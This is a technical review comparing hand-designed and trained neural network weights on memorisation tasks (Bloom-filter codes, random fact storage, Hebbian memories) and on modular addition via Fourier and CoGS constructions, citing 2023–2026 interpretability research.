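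The encoder and decoder also adapt to each other. Replacing the trained network's decoder with a scaled pseudoinverse raises the loss to 1.15, which is worse than the simple copy with two encoder values. A network trained from the start with its decoder tied to the pseudoinverse reaches 1.05. The fine details of the trained encoder therefore help mainly with the decoder it was trained with, so copying one exactly and simplifying the other can be worse than simplifying both.

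Borobia and colleagues found a related effect in networks trained on the same task with 50 to 200 neurons. When they fixed a random encoder and trained only the decoder, it let through about 1.9 times as much squared interference as the best linear read-out of that encoder, because this cut the fourth-power loss to less than a quarter of the pseudoinverse's. When they trained both parts together, interference was within 3% of the minimum and the loss improved even more. Training the encoder can therefore remove a conflict between low interference and low loss that training the decoder alone can't avoid.

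It is unclear how the 12% gap changes with network size. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also trained a network with 500 neurons and 1,000 features, and it spread its error almost as evenly as the smaller one, but they didn't build a copy of it. Borobia and colleagues measured a shrinking lead over random directions, but this doesn't answer the question because they measured linear thresholds rather than the loss, and the comparison was with random directions rather than well-designed codewords.

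### A network that learned a Bloom filter

Gibson (2026) found similar codewords in a network with a different task. The input is a weighted sum of a few items from a large vocabulary. The network has to give each of those items the same probability and all others almost none, whatever the weights. So it only has to identify which items are present, while the ReLU network also has to output their values.

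The trained network appears to use a close relative of the *Bloom filter*, a method Burton Bloom invented in 1970 for checking whether an item belongs to a set without storing the whole set. Each item has a codeword, which is a few switches chosen from a row. Adding an item turns on all its switches. To check an item, one tests whether all its switches are on.

Suppose the codewords are {1, 4} for A, {2, 7} for B, {4, 7} for C and {3, 9} for D. Adding A and B turns on switches 1, 2, 4 and 7. Checking all four items correctly finds A and B and rejects D, but it also reports C, because A turned on switch 4 and B turned on switch 7. A Bloom filter occasionally gives false positives like this, but it never misses an item that is in the set.

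These false reports quickly become rare as codewords get longer. With 50 switches, codewords of length five and two items in the set, about 19% of the switches are on. The chance that all five switches of a given item outside the set are on is about 0.19⁵, or one in 4,000. Doubling both the number of switches and the codeword length reduces that chance to about one in 16 million.

In Gibson's network, large weights mark the positions in an item's codeword. A position shared by several active items starts with a higher value than a position that belongs to only one. The hidden layer removes most of the excess, so all positions that are on end up with similar values. The output for each item then depends on how much of its codeword is on. In the cases Gibson examined, an item with one position missing received noticeably less probability than one with a complete codeword. The network also produced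 false positives as expected. When the codewords of the active items together covered another item's codeword, the network gave that item about the same probability as the correct ones.

*The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) reports similar behavior in language models. Some attention heads, the components that let a model look back at earlier text, respond to almost every repeated word or word fragment. They also sometimes produce a false positive by responding to a different word or fragment with a similar meaning.

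When two active items in a Bloom filter share positions, fewer switches are on in total, so a false positive is less likely. In the ReLU network, by contrast, overlap between two active features distorts the values of both. Even in a Bloom filter, a designer can't make all codewords overlap heavily, because items with nearly the same codeword would be hard to tell apart.

Gibson also wrote down weights that implement a Bloom filter exactly. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that the trained network outperformed the designed alternatives here too, and that nearly the same details remain unexplained in both projects. The weights inside a codeword are unequal, and the decoder differs slightly from a scaled pseudoinverse. Gibson's network was trained with a loss that compares probabilities, so the fourth-power loss can't be the only reason for these differences.

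Some of the variation in the weights of Gibson's network may have little effect on its performance. The weights in a codeword vary, but their combined effect on the output is nearly the same for every item, and many sets of unequal weights can give the same total. This can't fully explain the unequal weights in the ReLU network, because making them equal raises its loss.

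## How many facts can hand-set weights store, compared with trained ones?

No general rule separates Babe Ruth, who was a famous athlete, from Peyton Ruth, who was not, so a network has to memorise the names. Trained networks usually store more facts per weight than hand-built ones. Several published constructions store about a tenth as many facts as a trained network of the same size, or need about ten times as many weights to store the same number. On one version of the task, though, constructions designed by AI agents may already match trained networks.

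### Eight famous names

A small 2026 experiment used the names of eight famous athletes. The input was one first name and one last name, and the network had to pick out the eight real combinations from the 64 possible.

In the first hand-built network, each athlete has a three-digit binary code, such as 000 for Babe Ruth, 010 for Peyton Manning and 111 for Michael Jordan. The network has six neurons, one for each possible value of each digit. Each neuron has a weight of 1 from every first and last name whose code has that value at that digit, a weight of 0 from all other names, and a bias of −1, so it outputs 1 if both names' codes have the value and 0 otherwise. The six outputs add up to the number of digits on which the two codes agree. The network subtracts 2.5 from this total and accepts the pair if the result is positive.

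| Input | Codes | Digits that agree | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peyton Manning | 010 and 010 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Peyton Ruth | 010 and 000 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Babe Jordan | 000 and 111 | 0 | −2.5 |

Doubling the number of athletes adds one digit, which takes two more neurons, so 64 athletes need only 12 neurons. This is computation in superposition, because every neuron helps to recognise half of the athletes.

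The researchers then trained a six-neuron network on the same task. A couple of its neurons worked roughly as in the design. Others worked in pairs, using a trick the researchers hadn't thought of, in which each first name has a score and the matching last name has the opposite score. If Babe is 1, Ruth −1, Peyton 2 and Manning −2, both real names add up to 0, but Peyton Ruth adds up to 1 and Babe Manning to −1.

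Two neurons can detect any total other than zero, since one outputs max(0, total) and the other outputs max(0, −total). Both output zero only for a famous pair. The researchers used only this trick to build a second network by hand, which can memorise any number of athletes with two neurons. They found this better construction by studying what the trained network had learned.

Using two neurons instead of six saves less than it seems to. The six-neuron network has 96 input weights, each 0 or 1. The two-neuron network has only 32, but they must take 16 different values, from −8 to 8 without zero. Longer lists need finer distinctions, so each weight has to hold more information. This is why memory comparisons usually count weights or bits instead of neurons.

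The trick also discards the athlete's identity. Every famous pair produces the same two zeros, so a later layer couldn't use them to determine which sport the person played. In the six-neuron network, the three active neurons give the athlete's code. The researchers expect networks to use something like the six-neuron design when a task requires the person's identity, but they haven't tested this.

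Repeated names cause another problem. Suppose the list includes Michael Jordan, Michael Johnson and Magic Johnson. If Michael is 3, then Jordan and Johnson must both be −3, so Magic must also be 3, and the network wrongly accepts Magic Jordan.

Training doesn't always find the trick when a network has only two neurons. It found it reliably when the researchers started from suitable scores, but otherwise it needed help, such as extra noise. As with |x|, the smallest network that can do the task is hard to train.

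### Random facts that share words

Real facts often reuse the same words, so a fair test of memory should too. In an open challenge from July 2026, different facts share tokens (the units of text that a language model reads, here just numbered symbols). Each fact consists of two input tokens and a label. The pairs and labels are random, so there is no pattern to exploit.

The network is

scores = U · max(0, E₁[a] + E₂[b])

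where E₁[a] is the list of weights from first token a to the neurons, E₂[b] is the same for second token b, and U is the decoder. The label with the highest score is the network's answer. There are no biases, and the layer has fewer neurons than there are tokens.

The challenge's designers arrived at this network by removing parts from a one-layer transformer, the architecture behind language models. The hidden layer mattered most, and adding it let the transformer learn 60% to 373% more facts, depending on the other parts. Attention, which normally moves information between tokens, did no better than adding up the two tokens' weights.

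Sharing tokens limits what one neuron can do. Suppose a neuron must be silent for the pairs (A, p) and (B, q), so its input for each is zero or less. Its input for any pair is the sum of two weights, one for each token, so its inputs for these two pairs have the same total as its inputs for (A, q) and (B, p). The inputs for (A, q) and (B, p) therefore can't both be positive, and the neuron must be silent for at least one of them, whatever that pair's label is. Magic Jordan is an example of this problem.

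### Storing facts as silence

The designers' own construction allows these accidental silences but makes them unlikely to matter. The designers assign each label a set of neurons, with overlaps between the sets, and choose the encoder so that all of a label's neurons are silent for that label's facts.

Suppose the facts for one neuron's labels are (A, p), (A, q), (B, q) and (C, r). The recipe sets the neuron's weights in three steps:

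1. The most frequent first token, A, and the most frequent second token, q, get a weight of −1. (With more tokens, a tuned fraction of the most frequent ones do.)
2. The fact (C, r) contains neither of these, so C and r get 0.
3. All remaining tokens get 1.

The neuron then gives the following outputs, with its own facts in bold:

| | p (1) | q (−1) | r (0) | s (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (−1) | **0** | **0** | 0 | 0 |
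| B (1) | 2 | **0** | 1 | 2 |
| C (0) | 1 | 0 | **0** | 1 |
| D (1) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

It is silent for all four of its own facts and, by accident, for four of the 12 other pairs.

The decoder gives each label a weight of −2 from its own neurons and 0 from all others. The correct label's neurons are all silent, so it always scores exactly 0, while a wrong label scores less than 0 if any of its neurons is active. The network can make a mistake only when all of a wrong label's neurons are silent. If each is silent by accident a third of the time, independently of the others, a wrong label with ten neurons has about a one in 59,000 chance of tying with the correct one.

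This is close to a Bloom filter, with silent neurons in place of set bits. The network never misses the right label but sometimes also reports a wrong one. The designers chose silence as the signal because a ReLU turns every negative input into exactly zero. Active neurons can vary in strength, so if activity were the signal, a wrong label with a few very active neurons could beat the right one.

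Adding neurons to each label also means that each neuron serves more labels and has to be silent for more facts, which produces more accidental silences. The designers searched for the best number of neurons per label at each size.

### Ten times fewer facts

The designers measured the largest number of facts each network could store at 90% and 100% accuracy. They also tested a hybrid network with the recipe's encoder and a trained decoder. The exponents below describe how capacity grows with width.

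| Network | Facts at 90% accuracy | Exponent | Facts at 100% accuracy | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 1 | 1.97 | 1 | 2.04 |
| Hybrid | 1/3.5 | 2.04 | 1/3.5 | 2.09 |
| Construction | 1/9.7 | 1.93 | about 1/27 at one size, and falling | lower |

At 90% accuracy, all the exponents are close to 2. This is expected if each weight holds a fixed amount of information, because the number of weights grows with the square of the width. The difference between 1.93 and 1.97 would widen the gap by only about 3% each time the width doubles, which is well within the uncertainty of the fit. At this accuracy, the construction's capacity therefore grows at roughly the right rate but is smaller than that of trained networks by a roughly constant factor.

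At 100% accuracy, the gap grows with size. The designers suspect a flaw in their algorithm, and the hybrid's results suggest that the flaw is in the decoder, since training the decoder alone stops the gap from widening. The gap probably widens because 100% accuracy allows no ties, whereas 90% accuracy allows the same share of ties at every size. With 10,000 facts, the chance of a tie per fact has to be below about one in 10,000 and keep falling as the number of facts grows. A trained decoder can adjust its weights to fix the few facts that fail, but the recipe uses −2 everywhere.

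Training the decoder raises capacity at 90% accuracy by a factor of about 2.8 (9.7 divided by 3.5), and training the encoder as well raises it by another factor of 3.5. Networks with a random encoder and a trained decoder stored considerably fewer facts than the hybrid, which uses the recipe's encoder. The random encoder's exponent was above 2, so its disadvantage may shrink in larger networks. In the Universal-AND task, by contrast, a random first layer did nearly as well as a trained one.

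Trained networks also store the facts differently. When a trained network held only as many facts as the recipe could store, its encoder weights formed three clusters, somewhat like the recipe's −1, 0 and 1. When it held as many facts as it could, the clusters blurred together. The trained network's labels also seemed to correspond to patterns of active neurons instead of silent ones. A better version of the recipe might therefore match the trained network's capacity without explaining how the trained network works.

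### When one more neuron is enough

The challenge requires the layer to have fewer neurons than there are tokens, because with one more neuron than there are tokens, a simple construction stores the label of every possible pair with perfect accuracy.

Each first token gets its own neuron. The token has a weight of 0 to that neuron and a large negative weight to the other token neurons, which switches them off. The weight from second token b to the neuron of first token a is the number of the label for (a, b). For example, if the label for (a, b) is 3, neuron a outputs 3 and the other token neurons output 0.

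The extra neuron always outputs 1, and the decoder needs it to turn the number 3 into a vote for label 3. If h is the active neuron's output, one suitable score for label l is

2·l·h − l²

With h = 3, labels 1 to 5 score 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5, so label 3 wins. The formula works for any label because it equals h² − (h − l)², which is largest when l equals h.

The second tokens' weights are a copy of the table of facts. The designers think this construction is close to the theoretical limit on capacity, but they doubt that training would find it, because only two neurons are active for each fact.

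One reader of the challenge suggested using the same idea in a narrower layer by ignoring every first token that has no neuron. With half as many neurons as tokens, the network could still store half of all possible pairs. But the challenge's facts are a random sample of pairs, so about half of them would start with an ignored token and the network couldn't reach 90% accuracy.

### Training isn't the upper limit

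The gap is between the number of facts that hand-set weights store and the number that trained weights store, and training can store far fewer facts than the network could hold. Another reader showed this for one of the transformer variants that the designers had tested, which had normalisation but no biases and no connection around the hidden layer. After training, that variant stored at most 504 facts, compared with 832 when the reader turned normalisation off.

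Normalisation rescales a list of numbers to a standard size by multiplying them all by the same positive number. A ReLU preserves this factor, because max(0, tz) equals t·max(0, z) for any positive t, and so does a layer without biases. The final scores therefore all change by the same factor, and the highest-scoring answer stays the same. So any weights that work without normalisation also work with it.

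The reader confirmed this by taking weights that had learned 672 facts without normalisation and copying them into the variant that had learned no more than 504 in training. With the copied weights, the variant got all 672 right. By the same argument, it can hold at least 832 facts, 65% more than the 504 it learned in training.

Part of the cause seems to be a version of the dead neuron problem. If every neuron is inactive for a fact, the layer outputs zero and gradient descent can't correct that output. Adding a bias after the hidden layer raised the trained capacity to 1,024, all the facts in the test. The reader thought this was only part of the explanation, because it doesn't show why turning off normalisation helps.

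A construction could therefore beat training on this task without being the best possible network. This may already have happened. In a reply to readers, one of the challenge's designers reported that AI agents had found constructions that perform about as well as trained networks, and sometimes slightly better. The designer was still checking them before publication, and had set the agents to look for constructions whose weights and neuron activity also resemble those of trained networks.

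If these constructions follow the challenge's rules, the factor of 9.7 measured how good one recipe was in July 2026, not a limit on hand-set weights. How much people would learn from a recipe that an AI system wrote is a separate question.

### Bits per weight

We can compare different memory tasks by counting how many bits of information each weight stores. A label chosen at random from L equally likely options contains log₂L bits, so 1,000 facts with 16 possible labels contain 4,000 bits. A network that stores them all in 2,000 weights holds 2 bits per weight.

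Newgas, who trained the Universal-AND network, also measured storage capacity on a simpler memory task in *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025), published under the pen name Boris the Brave. The network receives two tokens and has to output 0 or 1 according to a random table that covers every pair. Trained networks learned the whole table with about one weight for every two entries, or 2 bits per weight. The best hand-set construction reached 1.58 bits per weight.

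The post gives a small example of how a construction can work:

| | Second token 1 | Second token 2 | Second token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First token 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First token 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Two neurons are enough for this table. One is active when the first token is 1 or 3 and the second token is 1 or 3, which covers the four corners. The other is active when the first token is 1 or 2 and the second token is 2, which covers the remaining two entries that are 1. Each neuron computes an AND, using weights of 1 from its chosen tokens and a bias of −1. Adding the two outputs gives the table.

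Building the network then means writing the table as a sum of simple patterns, one for each neuron. Trained networks appear to do something similar, but they can also use fractional weights and subtract patterns. Boris the Brave could not work out exactly how they do it.

A trained network's advantage here is only about 27%, far less than in the 2026 challenge. The tasks differ in ways that could explain this, such as the number of labels and whether every pair has an answer. A small gap on one memory task therefore doesn't guarantee a small gap on another.

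The trained figure also varies. *Memory 2* (Liu, 2026) measured about 2.4 bits per weight in a trained two-layer network and found that capacity grows in proportion to the number of weights. No one yet knows why the figure is 2.4. The memory each weight takes up doesn't explain it, since computers usually store a weight in 16 or 32 bits.

### A memory with a formula

The constructions so far take tokens as inputs. In a language model, a fact-storing layer instead receives a list of numbers, called a key, and must produce an output that points to the right answer, called a value. For example, the key might represent France and the value Paris.

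The oldest recipe for such a memory is the *Hebbian memory*, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb. It multiplies each value by its key and adds the results into one matrix:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

Given a query q, the matrix returns

Wq = v₁(k₁·q) + v₂(k₂·q) + …

This is a sum of the stored values, each weighted by how similar its key is to the query. If the keys are at right angles, a query with k₁ returns exactly v₁. If they overlap, the result also includes some of the other values, which interfere with v₁. The matrix also has a fixed size, so it can't hold more facts unless the keys and values get longer.

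Garcia and colleagues remove this limit by passing the keys through a hidden layer first:

output = B·φ(x), where φ(x) = (Ax) ⊙ (Gx)

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A and G are random matrices with one row for each hidden neuron, so each neuron computes two random weighted sums of the key and multiplies them. B is a Hebbian memory that uses φ(k) in place of k:

B = (v₁φ(k₁)ᵀ + v₂φ(k₂)ᵀ + … ) / F

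where F is the number of facts. Only B depends on the facts, and computing it takes a single pass through them. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, a shorter account of the same work, describe the result as a soft lookup, because it compares the query with every stored key and returns a weighted sum of the values.

The multiplication changes how the network measures similarity. For one neuron with random weights a and g, the product of its outputs for key k and query q is

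(a·k)(a·q) × (g·k)(g·q)

Averaged over random weights, (a·k)(a·q) and (g·k)(g·q) are each proportional to k·q, so the average of the whole expression is proportional to (k·q)². Because of the squaring, a stored key with an overlap of 0.1 has a similarity of 0.01, while a perfect match still has a similarity of 1.

A layer with a limited number of neurons only approximates this average. With 1,000 neurons, keys and values of 1,000 entries each, and 10,000 random facts, the similarity between two different keys is typically off by about 0.03. Two values also typically overlap by about 0.03, so each stored fact adds an error of about 0.001 to the score of a wrong answer. These random errors grow with the square root of the number of facts, so 10,000 facts add up to an error of about 0.1. The correct answer scores about 1 and the highest of the 9,999 wrong ones scores about 0.4, so almost every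 query succeeds. With 100,000 facts, the errors grow to about 0.3 and the highest wrong score is above 1.

### The right growth rate

Garcia and colleagues turn this reasoning into a theorem about the *margin*, which is how far the right answer's score exceeds that of the best wrong one. For keys and values spread evenly in all directions, the smallest margin over all facts is at least

1 − C·√(F·log F / (m·d))

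where m is the number of neurons, d is the length of the keys and values, and C is a constant. The network stores every fact when this is above zero, which requires m·d to be proportional to F·log F. The number of weights is 3·m·d, so it grows at the same rate.

If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the number of weights cannot grow more slowly than this under any recipe, because F facts with F possible answers contain F·log₂F bits. But the theorem assumes weights of unlimited precision. With limited precision, the construction's total number of bits exceeds the minimum by a logarithmic factor.

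Keys and values in language models are unevenly spread, and crowding in either causes more interference. Garcia and colleagues extended the theorem with factors that measure this crowding, and the extended theorem's predictions closely followed the margins they measured. The gap between constructed and trained networks stayed about the same with uneven keys and values.

They also prove that any network of this form is equivalent to a Hebbian memory, provided that the measure of similarity corrects for correlations between the hidden neurons. The proof is a short piece of algebra in which this correction cancels out. The result holds for nearly any choice of A and G, so it can't explain which choices training tends to produce or why those store more facts.

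### What the trained network does better

The random matrices account for much of the basic construction's weakness. Garcia and colleagues tested two improved versions. One keeps A and G random but corrects for correlations between the hidden neurons, so that fewer wrong keys look similar to the query. The other is the least-squares version described earlier, which needs about 6 to 10 times as many weights as a trained network. (The shorter account gives that range for the constructed networks in general, but the paper's more specific statement is the one to rely on.)

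An earlier construction by Dugan and colleagues shows in more detail where weights are wasted. It needs about 20 times as many weights as a trained network and splits the work between two parts that can be replaced separately.

The encoder converts each key into a short code, and the decoder expands that code into an output that points to the right value. The code can be short because a random projection from many dimensions to fewer roughly preserves which directions are close together. If the values are well spread out, the code's length needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of values.

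The encoder must produce the exact code for every key. In the simplest case, each key x has a 1 in position i, a −1 in position j, and zeros elsewhere. The encoder computes one number of the code by summing the entries of max(0, x) ⊙ (Ax). The ReLU keeps only position i, and A contains the number to return for each combination of i and j. This is almost the same as the lookup table with one extra neuron, in which one token selects a neuron and the other supplies the answer.

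For general keys, Dugan and colleagues choose the selecting weights at random and then solve linear equations for A. The equations have an exact solution for almost any set of keys if A has at least as many entries as there are keys.

The team then replaced the hand-built parts with trained ones:

| Encoder | Decoder | Increase in capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | Hand-built | 1× |
| Trained | Hand-built | about 3× |
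| Hand-built | Trained | about 4× |
| Trained | Trained | about 8× |

Both parts were wasteful, and neither caused most of the gap. If the two improvements were independent, they would multiply to 12, so the factor of 8 suggests they overlap.

Even with both parts trained, the network fell short of an ordinary trained one. Dividing the original factor of 20 by 8 leaves a gap of about 2.5, although the paper also gives it as about 4. The remaining gap must come from the design itself or from how the team trained the parts. One likely cause is that the encoder has to produce every number in the code exactly, while an ordinary trained network only has to give the right value the highest score and can use whichever outputs are easiest to produce.

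The best output for retrieving a value can differ from the value itself. Suppose two values on the same line are 1 and 2, and the first is the correct one. An output of 1 scores 1 × 1 = 1 for the first value and 1 × 2 = 2 for the second, so it picks the wrong one. An output of −1 scores −1 and −2, so it correctly picks the first. Dugan and colleagues calculate the best output for each value and use it as the target, while the basic Hebbian formula uses the values themselves.

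They also found that a single measure of how easy the values are to tell apart explained more than 97% of the variation in the number of weights needed, in both constructed and trained networks. The theory is therefore right about what makes a set of facts hard to store, even though trained networks store the same facts in far fewer weights.

The challenge's designers came across this construction just before they published their own. In preliminary tests, an adapted version stored more facts than both their recipe and their hybrid network, but far fewer than a trained network. They kept their own recipe as the main example because they thought gradient descent was unlikely to find anything like the other construction.

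### Inside a transformer

A fact-storing layer in a language model rarely receives a perfect key, because the attention layer before it has to pick out the relevant words from the surrounding text and mixes in some of the others. Garcia and colleagues tested this with sequences of meaningless tokens that contained one key. They froze a finished fact-storing layer inside a one-layer transformer and trained the rest to output the matching value.

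In this setting, their best construction needed at most three times as many weights as a trained layer, compared with 6 to 10 times when they tested the layers alone. The older construction needed 15 to 63 times as many weights as theirs.

The gap probably shrinks because a noisy key requires a larger margin. A layer can store every fact with a margin just above zero, but then a small error in the key can change the answer. In a separate experiment, trained layers became useful inside a transformer only once their smallest margin was well above zero. A trained layer therefore can't store as many facts inside a transformer as it can alone, so it loses part of its advantage. Dugan and colleagues similarly found that layers that stored facts more efficiently were harder for a transformer to use.

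For the Hebbian construction, the theory gives the size of error that the layer can tolerate as roughly

√(d / (F·log F))

With d = 1,000 and 10,000 facts, this is about 0.1 for keys of length 1, ignoring constant factors. With 100,000 facts it is about 0.03, so the attention layer has to be more precise as the memory stores more facts.

Garcia and colleagues also used hand-built layers to edit the facts in a trained model. They trained a one-layer transformer on sentences about books and their authors, then changed some of the facts by replacing the fact-storing layer without retraining anything else. They scored the result from 0 to 1 on whether the new facts were correct, including when the question was reworded, and whether the other facts were unchanged. With hand-built layers, the score stayed above 0.98 when they changed up to 10% of the facts. The best existing editing method scored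 0.847 in the same test.

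## Do trained networks use the constructions that theory predicts for modular and binary addition?

A network can learn addition as a rule, whereas it has to memorise random facts one by one. Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number, the modulus, so with a modulus of 7, 3 + 6 is 2. Trained networks usually solve this task with weights that can be written down almost completely from theory, and the best constructions perform at least as well as trained networks. On ordinary binary addition, a trained network used a method that its author hadn't thought of, but a designer can easily copy it.

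### Adding numbers on a circle

The *Fourier method* turns each number into an angle. With a modulus of 7, the number n becomes n sevenths of a full turn, so 3 is 154° and 6 is 309°. These add up to 463°. A full turn brings an angle back to where it started, so 463° is equivalent to 103°, which is two sevenths of a turn, and the answer is 2.

To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate c the score cos(2π(a + b − c)/7). The right answer scores 1, the highest possible value, but its neighbours score 0.62. The network can widen this margin by repeating the calculation at other *frequencies*. At frequency k, the number n becomes k·n sevenths of a turn. The right answer scores 1 at every frequency, while the scores of the wrong answers vary:

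| Candidate answer to 3 + 6 | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

The margin grows from 0.38 with one frequency to 3.5 with all three. Higher frequencies repeat these scores, so an odd modulus p has only (p − 1)/2 different frequencies.

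### The method in trained transformers

Nanda, Chan and colleagues found this method in the weights of small transformers trained on addition modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). Training used 30% of all pairs of numbers. The networks soon memorised those pairs, but began to answer the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed improvement known as *grokking*.

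The main network used five of the 56 possible frequencies, and four others trained from different random starts used three or four. With a modulus this large, a single frequency leaves too small a margin between right and wrong answers. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out.

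Nanda and colleagues then replaced the network's output scores with a weighted sum of its five cosines, fitting only the five weights. This reduced the loss about fivefold, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The idealised formula gives the scores but not the network weights that would produce them, so it is not a full construction. But its lower loss suggests that the network's departures from theory were mostly noise, whereas in compressed computation some departures lowered the loss.

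### Writing the weights down

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gave explicit weights for a simpler network, with one hidden layer whose neurons square their inputs. A neuron with frequency k computes

(cos(2πka/p + α) + cos(2πkb/p + β))²

and its weight to answer c is cos(2πkc/p + α + β). The angles α and β, called *phases*, shift the waves sideways.

Squaring the sum produces a product of two cosines, which contains a wave in a + b. Multiplying this wave by the output weight gives a term ½·cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is half the score that the Fourier method needs. The phases cancel in this term but remain in all the unwanted ones, such as a wave in 2a − c. If the designer draws the phases α and β at random for each neuron, the useful terms add up and the unwanted ones average out.

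Random weights compute ANDs in much the same way, and their averaging also leaves noise unless the network is wide. Gromov's trained networks learned waves of the predicted form, with output phases close to α + β, but they reached perfect accuracy at a smaller width than the formula did. Gromov's explanation is that training adjusts the individual phases so that the unwanted terms cancel better than they would by chance.

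The formula also works with ReLU neurons but needs more of them. Gromov showed this only by experiment, but *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with random phases gives the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the network gets wider. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves a similar result for weights that follow square waves.

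Trained ReLU networks seem to rely on the same mechanism as networks that use squaring. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues trained a ReLU network on addition modulo 23, then replaced the ReLU with squaring without retraining. The network still got every answer right. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a neuron in a model trained on a more complicated arithmetic task matched Gromov's formula almost perfectly.

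### Choosing the phases exactly

Tian's *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets* shows that a designer can cancel every unwanted term exactly with six squaring neurons per frequency, without relying on random phases. The table shows one such group at frequency 1, with a modulus of 7 and inputs 3 and 6. The last column is what each neuron adds to the score of the right answer, 2.

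| Phase α | Phase β | Output phase | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 0° | −0.02 |
| 120° | 120° | 240° | 0.19 |
| 240° | 240° | 120° | −0.02 |
| 90° | −90° | 0° | −0.33 |
| 210° | 30° | 240° | 3.55 |
| 330° | 150° | 120° | −0.37 |

The contributions add up to exactly 3·cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) for any inputs a and b and any candidate answer c, even though they look haphazard.

Tian's CoGS (composing global solutions) theory builds this group from two smaller ones. The trio in the top three rows cancels every unwanted term except the waves in 2a − c and 2b − c. A pair of neurons with phases (0°, 0°) and (90°, −90°) cancels those two waves but leaves others. The designer combines the groups by making one neuron for each pairing of a trio neuron with a pair neuron and adding their phases, which gives 3 × 2 = 6 neurons. Each unwanted term in the combined group is proportional to the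 product of its values in the smaller groups, so it vanishes if either of them cancels it.

A network can then combine groups of neurons for different frequencies, because their effects add up. Using all the frequencies takes 3(p − 1) neurons for a modulus of p, or 18 when p = 7, and gives a loss of zero.

A smaller group of 2 × 2 = 4 neurons can also be used, which cancels everything except a constant added to each candidate answer's score regardless of the inputs. A single six-neuron group with slightly modified output weights can cancel these constants for all the other frequencies. The whole network then needs only 2p neurons and still has zero loss.

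### How often training finds these solutions

Tian trained networks with 512 neurons on moduli of 23, 71 and 127, with five runs each, and found that every frequency ended up with a group of four or six neurons. Tian then searched for a way to split each group into the smaller parts that the theory predicts, and reports that about 95% of the groups split this way. The detailed figures imply that about 95% of groups matched a known construction for a modulus of 23, and about 98% for 71 and 127.

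Some of the remaining groups didn't split into smaller parts, including about 6% of the six-neuron groups for a modulus of 23 (a figure that varied widely between runs) and 1.5% of the four-neuron groups for 127. Another 1% to 2% did split, but into parts that matched no known construction. Tian attributes these mostly to unfinished training and describes them as near misses. The test for a match was fairly loose, allowing a difference of up to about 10%, so trained and theoretical weights share a structure but aren't identical.

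The proportions of four-neuron and six-neuron groups give an estimate of how many neurons the trained networks really used:

| Modulus | Trained network (estimate) | Smallest CoGS construction | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 55 | 46 | 20% |
| 71 | 158 | 142 | 11% |
| 127 | 273 | 254 | 7% |

By this measure the construction is slightly better than the trained network, and the difference shrinks as the modulus grows.

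CoGS doesn't fully explain which solutions training selects. Some valid combinations never appeared in the trained networks. Where the theory allows any phase, the trained values clustered around a few symmetric choices. Tian leaves the reason to future work.

### Why extra neurons help

A network needs only 254 neurons to add modulo 127, but training works better with more. An analysis by He and colleagues suggests one reason. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all the frequencies. The frequency that starts with the largest weights and the best-aligned phases grows fastest and comes to dominate the neuron, so chance largely decides which frequency each neuron learns.

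Suppose a network has 66 neurons for the 11 frequencies of modulus 23, an average of six each, and each neuron is assigned a frequency at random. Any given frequency then has a 14% chance of getting fewer than four neurons, so this will usually happen to one or two of the 11. With 512 neurons, the average is 47, and it is practically impossible for any frequency to get fewer than four. He and colleagues' network had 512 neurons and used all 11 frequencies, with phases spread evenly around the circle.

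This is a simplification, since neurons affect one another later in training. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) also shows that a neuron trained alone does not always settle on one frequency.

Another reason, from Tian, is that the useful and unwanted terms in an extremely wide network change almost independently, so reducing one error doesn't increase another. The proof covers only the start of training and a simplified loss.

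Extra neurons can't remove the waves in 2a − c and 2b − c from He and colleagues' network, because it uses the same input weights for both numbers. This forces α and β to be equal, which rules out the (90°, −90°) trick. The waves raise the scores of the answers 2a and 2b by half as much as the right answer's score is raised. The network still chooses correctly, but with a smaller margin.

### How many frequencies and neurons are enough?

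In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found that the number of frequencies a network learns depends on its architecture. Networks with one hidden layer and a separate input for each number learned nearly all of them. Adding a second hidden layer, or a trainable layer that first converts each number into a list of values, reduced the number of frequencies to a handful. Nanda and colleagues' transformers had such a trainable layer, which is why they used so few.

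A handful of frequencies is enough because each added one rules out more wrong answers. McCracken and colleagues prove that, with a modulus of 113, four random frequencies have at least an even chance of giving a margin above 10% of the right answer's score. A modulus ten times larger needs only six. The researchers don't know why the architecture makes this difference.

*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem by Morwani and colleagues about networks with at least 4(p − 1) squaring neurons. If such a network has the largest possible margin for the size of its weights, each neuron must have a single frequency, and every frequency must appear in at least one neuron.

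The training method also affected how many frequencies networks relied on in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026). With a modulus of 31, networks relied on a small set of frequencies under both learning rules, but one rule spread that reliance over more of them.

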